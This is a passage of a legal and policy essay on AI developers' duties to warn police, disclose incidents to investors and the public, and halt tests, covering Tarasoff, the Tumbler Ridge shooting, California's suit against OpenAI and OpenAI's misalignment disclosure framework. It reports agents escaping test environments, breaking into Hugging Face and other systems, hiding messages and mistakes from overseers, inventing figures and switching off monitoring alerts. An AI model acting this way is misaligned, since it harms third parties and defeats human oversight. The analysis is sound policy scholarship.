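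The habit of discretion, by contrast, carries over well. A developer can warn a victim within hours and wait to tell the public until the victim has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's framework for publishing misalignment cases allows this delay by putting cases that involve third parties on its slowest track, so leaving the Medicare breach out of the reports published on 16 September did not violate the framework. Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before.

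### Tarasoff and the identifiable victim

The dangers discussed so far come from the developer's own models. Flags about users raise a harder problem, because the person who may do harm is a customer, and the company learns of the risk by reading what the customer wrote in private.

The leading American case began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers did so, thought him rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior ordered that no further action be taken. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

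In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, the therapist might warn the victim, tell the police or take some other step. The court made this a duty to protect, although lawyers often call it a duty to warn. It based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

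The university's side objected that therapists are bad at predicting violence and that patients who fear exposure will stop confiding in them. Both objections also apply to AI companies. The court accepted that confidentiality mattered but wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". Justice Mosk agreed with the result only in part. He would have limited the duty to therapists who had in fact predicted violence (actual knowledge) and excluded those who merely should have (constructive knowledge), because he doubted that anyone could say when a therapist should have predicted it.

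Later law narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court heard a case against a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and then killed one. The court found no duty to warn, because there was no identifiable victim and a general warning to the neighbourhood would have done little good. California's legislature then limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada took a slightly wider view of when a professional may break confidence. It required a clear risk of imminent serious injury or death to an identifiable person or group. A group was enough in that case, which concerned a man who planned to murder sex workers in one district of Vancouver.

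An AI company could face a case that it would have to treat like *Tarasoff*. If a guest tells a hotel's front-desk model that he will stab the night clerk when she comes on duty, and a reviewer reads this at noon, the threat is serious, the clerk is identifiable, and the company could call the hotel. Saying nothing would be hard to defend, but a court would still need a legal basis for a duty to warn. A chatbot provider has no professional training in judging patients and may have hundreds of millions of users, which weighs against a special relationship. But some users confide in chatbots much as they would in a therapist, and the company reads flagged conversations and decides who keeps an account. A plaintiff could also avoid the relationship question by arguing that the chatbot encouraged the attacker and so helped create the danger.

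### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia. The victims were the shooter's mother and half-brother, killed at home, and five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school.

OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025, over conversations about scenarios of gun violence. An automated system picked out the conversations and people then read them. Western Standard's *Law firm provides update on Tumbler Ridge family pursuing civil claims* describes a claim by an injured girl's family. The claim alleges that around 12 employees saw a risk of serious harm to others and thought Canadian police should know, and that leaders rejected the request. British Columbia makes a similar allegation, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia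 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The province alleges that the reviewers judged the risk credible and recommended a referral, and that leaders replied that the case did not meet a "higher threshold" for threats that were "credible and imminent".

OpenAI closed the account, but the shooter opened a second one and kept using ChatGPT. The company cited the shooter's privacy as a reason for not calling the police, and handed over the chat logs only after the shooting. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

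British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. They contend that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the killings, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. They accuse the defendants of negligence, selling a defective product, and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". The province wants the cost of a new school, changes to ChatGPT, and the chat logs, which it says OpenAI has refused to show it. At least 37 other American lawsuits concern the same shooting.

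The claim for aiding and abetting looks the weakest. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack, because failing to remove the attackers' organisation from the platforms did not amount to knowingly giving substantial help. That case arose under a federal terrorism statute, but the court relied on ordinary principles of liability. British Columbia has a somewhat stronger case than those relatives did, since OpenAI knew of one specific user, and the province also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thinking.

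Negligence fits the facts more closely. If the complaint is right, OpenAI's reviewers had concluded that the user was dangerous, which would satisfy even Justice Mosk's narrower version of the duty. OpenAI's best defenses are that the user identified no victim and that a call to the police might not have prevented the shooting eight months later. Accounts of the June 2025 conversations do not mention a named target or a school, and in the 1980 California case the duty did not cover a threat against nobody in particular. In *Tarasoff*, the psychologist did call the police, who questioned Poddar and released him. But a call would at least have given the Canadian police a reason to find out whether the shooter had access to guns.

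OpenAI's decision depended mostly on whether the threat was "imminent." That requirement makes sense when a company is deciding whether to hand over a person's messages in an emergency without going through the courts, and American law allows communication providers to disclose messages voluntarily in roughly those circumstances. It makes less sense as the test for taking any action at all. People who plan mass shootings may talk about them for months, and by the time a threat is imminent, the company may have banned the account and lost track of the user, as OpenAI did.

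After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible, so that a user need not specify a target, a means and a time, and that it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new rules. The complaint also cites a "red line" against violence that OpenAI added to its guidelines for model behaviour in December 2025, after its June decision. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of never delivering the safety reforms it promised. If the case goes ahead, the court may have to examine how OpenAI has applied the new rules.

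### Privacy and false alarms

If a company lowered its threshold for calling the police, it would report more dangerous people but also many more harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, and 20 of them are planning a serious attack. Software flags 18 of the 20, along with 0.01 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. If the company sent every flag to the police, about one referral in 560 would concern a real plan. If human reviewers first read the flagged conversations, dismissed 99 percent of the harmless ones and kept 15 of the 18 real ones, the police would receive about 115 names, and about one in eight would be planning an attack.

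A one-in-eight chance of a mass killing surely justifies a call, but the other hundred people would include novelists, teenagers showing off and people in distress, and some of them would find armed officers at the door. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, an essay about AI models that contact the police on their own initiative, observes that planning a murder differs from writing a murder mystery, but that neither a machine nor a person can always tell which a user has in mind. The essay also predicts that governments will insist on such reporting once they learn it is possible. A company that starts by reporting threats of murder could come under pressure to report drug use or illegal immigration.

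The invented numbers leave out another harm. A troubled user who knows that the company may call the police might say nothing, and so lose whatever help the chatbot or a reviewer could have offered. The therapists made this argument in *Tarasoff*. It is weaker for a company that already scans every conversation, but many users probably don't realise how closely it monitors them.

British Columbia replies that privacy was a poor excuse in this case. OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location, and its staff had already read the conversations. Its privacy policy for users outside the United States and Europe allowed but did not require it to share data with authorities to protect the public. Giving someone's messages to the police does differ from a company reading them, because only the police can arrest the person. But once about a dozen people have read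 a conversation and recommended a referral, most of the screening for false alarms is already complete.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. A company can measure this by sampling the cases they dismissed and asking the police what happened to the ones they referred. It can also match its response to the threat. For a vague but worrying conversation, it might give the police only a name and a short summary so they can check their own records, and hold back the full logs until a court orders their release or the threat becomes more specific. For a named victim and a definite plan, it should tell the police everything relevant at once and make sure that someone warns the victim. Watching for a second account under the same name or address would have taken OpenAI little effort and raised no new privacy problem.

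Companies also need to know whom to call. The false tip in Philadelphia did no harm because the website's filter treated it as spam, but a true tip sent through the same form might also have been filtered out. Police forces will need to set up a staffed contact point for AI companies, as Services Australia did in September, and the companies will need to use it sparingly enough that officers keep answering.

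## What investors and the public must be told

American law has no general rule that a business must publish bad news about itself. A company that finds out its model has broken into a hotel's server may have to report this to a regulator and notify the hotel, yet have no duty to tell anyone else. The law is much stricter about what a business chooses to say, especially to people buying its shares. A developer can usually keep quiet about models escaping from its test environments without breaking the law, but it may be committing fraud if it assures share buyers that the environments are secure while its managers know that models have escaped.

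### Silence and half-truths

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, applies whenever anyone buys or sells shares, including shares in a private company. One part of the rule forbids a company to make false statements of material fact or to leave out material facts if the omission makes its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered whether that part also covers a company that says nothing at all on a subject.

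Macquarie owned terminals that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that would take effect in 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its documents for investors. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell about 41 percent. Moab, an investment fund, sued, arguing that federal regulations required Macquarie to describe known trends that were likely to affect its business.

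The Court ruled unanimously that breaking this disclosure regulation does not by itself violate this part of Rule 10b-5. Silence violates that part only if it makes something the company did say a half-truth. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but not by saying nothing.

Suppose the developer of the hotel front-desk model sells shares a month after the model copied guests' passport scans. If its offering documents never mention how it tests models, a claim under this part of the rule would probably fail under *Macquarie*. If they describe the test environments as sealed but omit the copying, that description is a half-truth.

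*Macquarie* left other remedies in place. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can still act against a company that omits information its regulations require. Omissions carry the most legal risk when a company registers shares for sale to the public, as it does when going public, because buyers then have a stronger right to sue. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue if the registration statement left out a material fact that the regulations required, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

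These duties apply only if the fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may or may not happen, courts follow *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) and weigh both how likely the event is and how large it would be. A 5 percent chance of losing a $400 million contract is an expected loss of $20 million, which would matter a great deal to a company worth $200 million and very little to one worth $500 billion. In *Matrixx*, the Court refused to replace this judgment with a test of statistical significance.

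The financial loss from an AI incident can understate its importance to investors. A model's escape that cost no money may still show that the company cannot contain its next, more capable model, or that regulators are about to intervene.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

Companies that sell shares to the public must list the main risks to their business, and lawyers usually describe these risks as things that "may" or "could" happen. In two cases, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled on companies that described a risk this way after it had occurred.

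In March 2018 Google discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had left private data of up to about 500,000 users exposed for three years. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators and could bring the chief executive before Congress. Google fixed the fault but did not disclose it. The last annual report of its parent company, Alphabet, had warned that privacy failures could damage the business. In April and July Alphabet told investors that the risks in that report had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault in October, and Alphabet's shares fell.

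The appeals court let the investors' claim over these statements continue in 2021. It reasoned that warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has, and that fixing the software had not made the episode unimportant. The court dismissed claims about vaguer statements, such as general commitments to users' privacy, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

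The Facebook case went further. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data about tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook knew of the misuse by the end of 2015, but its annual report for 2016 described improper access to users' data as something that could happen and harm its business. Facebook argued that this was true because its business had not yet suffered. In 2023 the court held that presenting the breach as hypothetical could mislead investors even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. A dissenting judge thought the investors had to show that Facebook knew the damage to its business had begun.

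The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question. The ruling therefore stands in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Another federal appeals court has treated risk warnings as statements about the future, not about the past. That view has some merit, since few investors expect a list of things that "could" or "may" happen to be a record of past events. But an investor who reads that agents could break into another company's systems would surely want to know that they had done so last month.

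### Four business days for cyber incidents

Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company must also publish a short report within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. The report covers the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company. The US attorney general can allow a delay if publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

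The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. A company could avoid the deadline by never deciding, so the rule requires it to decide without unreasonable delay after discovery. The EU's guidelines on data breaches deal with slow investigations in much the same way. The company can report before it has a full account, state what it has not yet determined, and amend the report later.

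If OpenAI had been a listed company in July 2026, it could easily have met the rule in the Hugging Face case. It concluded on Monday 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If it had judged the incident material that day, its report would have been due on Friday 24 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

It is harder to say whether the rule would have applied. The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised event on or through the company's own systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The agents had taken control of OpenAI's internal software service and read hundreds of stored secrets, so the definition probably fits. The SEC has explained that an accidental event can count, so it would not matter that there was no human attacker. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal fits less well, because the data at risk belonged to somebody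 else. The rule was written for companies that are victims, but an AI developer's worst incidents may be the ones its models cause on other people's computers.

The rule suits AI agents in one respect: it treats a series of related events as one incident, so a company cannot judge thousands of small, related intrusions one at a time and find each immaterial.

### AI companies that sell shares

OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public. In September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, Altman put this off for the year and told *Fortune* that, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The SEC's four-day rule therefore does not yet apply to OpenAI, but Rule 10b-5 does, because it covers private sales of shares to employees, funds and other investors.

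Timing could matter a great deal in a claim under that rule. OpenAI's officials knew about the hijacked German wiki for weeks before Reuters reported it on 4 September. If the company had sold shares in August with a document warning that its agents might one day misuse other people's websites, a buyer could have relied on the Facebook ruling. OpenAI would have replied that a dormant programmers' wiki was not material to a company of its size, and it might have won. The Hugging Face intrusion would have been much harder to call immaterial, because it led to demands from state attorneys general within weeks.

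Anthropic made its 2026 securities filing after publishing several cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems. A company that has published such cases cannot safely present this kind of access as a mere possibility. But early publication protects shareholders, and it also gives the company a good defence, since investors who could read about an incident on its website will struggle to prove that the company hid the incident from them.

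Statements outside official filings can also lead to fraud claims. After the SolarWinds hack, the SEC sued the company for fraud. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but let the SEC pursue a claim about a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website, whose description of the company's security practices had allegedly been contradicted by its own staff. The SEC dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent. AI developers publish extensively about their safety practices, and buyers of their shares could rely on any of those statements.

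Investors' remedies are meant only to compensate people who paid too much for shares. They don't help a person whose data an AI agent copied, and a member of the public who owns no shares cannot use them.

### Misleading statements about catastrophic risk

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects a wider audience. It forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow the safety framework that the law requires them to publish. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The maximum penalty is the same as for failing to report an incident.

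Suppose a developer announces in June that its test models cannot reach the internet, although a team in another department saw them do so in May. The person who wrote the announcement may have believed it, which helps show good faith. But the statement may still have been unreasonable, because a careful company would have asked the people who run the tests before publishing it. A developer that fails to pass warnings upward may therefore make claims it cannot defend.

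The ban covers only false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could exaggerate how well its hotel model protects passport scans without breaking this law. Like the securities rules, the ban does not prohibit silence.

Besides the framework, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, summarising its assessment of catastrophic risk. This requirement does not cover models kept internal, such as the OpenAI model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. For such models, the developer gives the state confidential summaries and decides what to publish.

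### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. Bonta did not base the case on securities law. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

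According to the complaint, as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), about 1,200 agents took part in the message board and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, carrying out roughly 17,600 actions in two and a half days. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, knew they behave unpredictably, and tested them in an environment they could break out of.

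The state also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* pointed out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Nobody has published the list or the definition of losing control used to compile it. Some cases may be as minor as an agent reaching a public website. Most may fall outside SB 53's duty to report, which covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody.

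**Unfair competition.** This law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's case on fraud concerns assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave to customers and the public:

- that it conducted experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight
- that it monitored its models robustly
- that it tested them in secure sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage.

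Bonta contends that the assurances were misleading because OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and because it failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. The state also accuses OpenAI of allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

California has less to prove than an investor suing under Rule 10b-5, who must show that the company intended to deceive or was at least reckless. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that the statements were likely to deceive the public. The exact wording will matter, because courts tend to dismiss words like "robust" as too vague for anyone to rely on, whereas a claim of "constant oversight" can be checked against the records. OpenAI has published evidence that its staff did not know what the agents were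 doing between 11 and 13 July.

Some of the state's other evidence is weaker on this point. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's report in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This is a serious flaw, but a discovery in October does not show that OpenAI knew its earlier assurances were wrong. The state may not need to show this to win, though doing so would strengthen its claim that OpenAI acted knowingly.

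**Public nuisance.** Under California law, a public nuisance is a condition that harms or interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are polluted water and blocked roads. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value. It warns that agents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions", according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

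California courts have extended this doctrine before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. That case required actual knowledge of the hazard, so what OpenAI's staff observed in May and June 2026 could become important evidence. But lead paint was already on the walls of many homes, and their residents were already at risk. OpenAI could argue that its intrusions were separate events that it has since stopped, and that a possible attack on a hospital is a fear rather than a nuisance. The state's answer is that the danger is continuing because the intrusions kept happening.

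The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the nuisance, return money it gained through unfair competition, and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost the two named defendants $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be very large if the court instead counted each person who received a misleading assurance. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, based on about 240,000 misleading communications about pelvic implants at $1,250 each.

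### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since July the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

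The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations. But Bonta had said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and a defendant rarely escapes liability because the state has not sued its competitor. Other states have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, accusing the company of hiding ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. At least eight states have sued over the chatbot's alleged effects on its users, but those cases involve different facts from the intrusions.

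The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI told the state. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to describe every incident it knew about. OpenAI told NPR that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, because a briefing can be helpful without including the documents that a subpoena demands.

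California disputed OpenAI's claim about severity by pointing to the Medicare portal. Based on what the companies and governments have published, OpenAI's ranking of the Hugging Face incident as more severe than the portal incident looks reasonable, because its agents took private code from Hugging Face, while the portal held no personal records. But the ranking isn't an answer to the state's question, which was about all the incidents, including the less severe ones.

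The California Attorney General's complaint also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, the company learned of it from an alert by its own security tool. The difference matters because OpenAI would have a somewhat better defence if its monitoring detected the problem a week late than if it never did.

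Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge in the case could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that fuller account. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, but such investigations can take years.

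### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

Two months before California sued, OpenAI had begun publishing more than the law required. On 5 September, the day after Reuters reported the wiki episode, it promised a disclosure framework (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI published the framework on 16 September. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" because it had often waited to collect several cases into one report or had put them in the documents that accompany a new model (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

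Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what they still don't know, and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further work | Six business days |
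| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | Twelve business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, often involving third parties | No fixed date |

OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track of its framework (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for the kind of case the public has most reason to hear about. OpenAI could have set a maximum delay, as security researchers do for publishing flaws.

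Each report is meant to explain what the model did, whether it caused harm, how OpenAI found out, which questions remain open and what the company plans to do. OpenAI intends to publish even when it has not fully fixed the behaviour. Financial Express gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered the first six cases, all of which it published on 16 September:

| What the models did | Discovered in 2026 | Days until publication |
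|---|---|---|
| Inserted unrelated instructions into 27 task summaries | 9 August | 38 |
| Inserted instructions into summaries to hide mistakes from users | 9 July | 69 |
| Used an exposed access key, then invented the figures they could not find | 25 May | 114 |
| Uploaded a file about lakes to the internet in order to cite it | 25 May | 114 |
| Exchanged messages through an internal software repository | 25 May | 114 |
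| Shared files through public websites when told to use only local ones | 16 April | 153 |

A model's summary of its own work matters because the model reads it when it continues a long task. In the first case, the inserted text contained directions to ignore OpenAI's instructions and conceal the model's cheating. One passage read "You do not answer to corporations or governments", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The lakes case looks trivial by comparison, but it apparently dates from October 2025, which would mean nobody noticed it for about seven months.

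The software repository is the most revealing case. Its date and description match what OpenAI's internal team saw in late May, when agents were leaving one another messages, weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. If the framework had existed then, and reviewers had put the case on the twelve-day track, a report would have been due by 10 June. The on-call staff who let a hacking test run on 27 June could have read it. Having to write a public report might also have made the company gather its own observations in one place for the first time.

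### Who chooses what qualifies

The main objection to the framework is that OpenAI alone decides which cases to publish. An employee can ask for publication, but technical staff and then senior leaders make the decision, and no outsider sees the cases they reject. OpenAI warned that its six reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often models misbehave. The warning is fair, but it means nobody can use the reports to tell whether the problem is getting worse.

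OpenAI did not claim that the first six examples were a complete list, and they did not include the wiki, which had prompted the framework. Two months later California alleged that the company had counted more than 80 losses of control. The two figures may measure different things, since misalignment can be as mild as a hidden mistake, but the gap shows that six chosen examples are a poor guide to the total. OpenAI could improve on this by publishing each quarter how many cases staff flagged, how many it investigated and how many it rejected, with a sentence on the reasons.

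OpenAI defended itself by saying that no clear reporting standard existed. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objected that the company had signed one, the EU's Code of Practice. The objection is only partly right, because the Code covers events that cause serious harm and requires reports to officials, so it would not have determined when OpenAI should publish a case like the lakes file. The Code did show that a company can commit to deadlines that depend on an event's severity.

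OpenAI has said that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Until those measures are in place, a developer that publishes nothing about misalignment risks little under the rules on misleading statements, but an attorney general could sue one that promises to publish within twelve business days and then quietly withholds an embarrassing case. This legal risk makes OpenAI's promise more credible than an ordinary corporate pledge, but it may also discourage competitors from making a similar one.

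### What other developers publish

Besides its Risk Reports, Anthropic has published long accounts of particular incidents, such as its models' intrusions into other organisations. It published its report on the false tip to the Philadelphia police nine business days after discovering the tip, which would have met OpenAI's twelve-day target. The Indian Express grouped Anthropic with Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that had reported similar incidents months after the fact. The delay in Anthropic's July report was mostly due to the time the company took to find the intrusions.

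Google published safety reports with two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, and concluded that the models were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm. Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research argued on 16 November that the evidence in the reports did not show that the risk of losing control was low. Westover and a colleague had also noticed that one report seemed to mention in passing that Google trains on its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such training can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour.

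A model safety report gives the developer's overall judgment of the danger, and critics can test its argument, as Westover and Kaufman did. But it may leave out individual incidents, such as an agent's escape. OpenAI's misalignment reports describe individual incidents but give no overall judgment. Outsiders need both, because they will find it hard to assess a reassuring conclusion without seeing the awkward cases, and will learn little from a handful of cases without an estimate of how common they are.

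The legal risks also differ. Google's parent company is listed, so it already has to follow the SEC's four-day rule and keep its risk warnings up to date, as it learned from Google+. Its phrase "highly unlikely" expresses an opinion, and the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a share-registration document can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed that opinion. A safety report is not such a document, but a court could apply a similar test under SB 53, because a statement about catastrophic risk has to be reasonable as well as sincere. Google would need to show that its tests could have revealed the danger if it existed.

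Outsiders sometimes publish findings about a model that its developer has not disclosed. In October the Canadian AI company Cohere announced that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA. Outsiders can run such tests only on models they can download or rent, which excludes the internal models behind OpenAI's worst incident, which only the company's own staff could observe.

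## When a test, a model or a release must be stopped

Stopping a test, a model or a release can remove a danger that a report would only describe, and either duty can arise first. If the hotel front-desk model locks a fire exit, the developer should switch it off within minutes and can write to the authorities the next day. If a guest blames the model for a serious injury and the logs are ambiguous, the developer may owe the EU a report based on reasonable suspicion, long before it knows whether to withdraw the model. A developer may also have good reason to stop work when it has no duty to report. OpenAI halted much of its research after its agents broke into Hugging Face, although the break-in fell outside California's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

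The evidence needed to justify a halt depends largely on what the halt costs. If an alert about the hotel model implies an expected loss of $40,000, pausing that run for an hour at a cost of $500 is easy to justify. Stopping all training for two weeks might cost $50 million and would need evidence that the fault could affect every run.

Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so a run can now be halted on very little evidence. Before this rule, on 27 June, on-call staff let the hacking test run because they had a plausible explanation for the alert. The new rule still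 depends on people and equipment. When a model reached the internet on 20 September, the 30 minutes ended at about 10:32, but the automatic brake failed and staff did not stop the run until 12:34.

### How a drug company stops a trial

American drug law contains one of the clearest duties to stop, in section 312.56 of Title 21, which eCFR's *Review of ongoing investigations* (1987) reproduces. If a sponsor determines that the drug it is testing presents "an unreasonable and significant risk to subjects", it must:

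1. end the trials that present the risk, as soon as possible and no later than five working days after determining that they should end
2. notify the FDA, all the ethics boards, and every doctor who has ever taken part
3. account for the remaining stocks of the drug
4. send the FDA a full report of what it did.

Suppose a patient testing a blood-pressure pill dies of liver failure, and the sponsor learns of it on Monday 1 March. If the pill may have caused the death, the sponsor has seven calendar days to report it, until 8 March. If the sponsor concludes on Thursday 4 March that the risk is unreasonable, it has until 11 March to end the trial, and should end it sooner if it can. If one death isn't enough to settle whether the risk is unreasonable, the sponsor still has to report it, but the trial may continue for months before the evidence justifies ending it, or may never have to be stopped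 early.

The word "unreasonable" lets a sponsor weigh the risk against the possible benefit. Severe nausea might be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer but not in a cold remedy. The threshold for stopping is therefore higher than the "reasonable possibility" that triggers a report.

The five days start when the sponsor reaches its own conclusion, so a reluctant sponsor could put off reaching one, but the FDA does not have to wait. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the agency can place a trial on clinical hold if it finds an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. The trial then cannot enroll new patients, and those already on the drug should come off it unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA can also end the sponsor's permission to test the drug, although under the rules in eCFR it generally tries informal talks or a hold first.

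The exception for patients already on the drug applies to AI too. Switching off the hotel model might leave every electronic door locked, so its developer needs a safe way to shut it down before a shutdown becomes necessary.

### Halts that rest on a developer's own rules

No American regulator has comparable power over an AI model in training. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that on 29 September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary statement of principles with President Trump, promising "robust internal controls". The EU's AI Act comes closer, since it lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing, but that power is designed for models on the market, not for experiments inside a laboratory.

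Most halts therefore depend on rules developers have written for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI promises to put safeguards in place before deploying a High model. It promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards.

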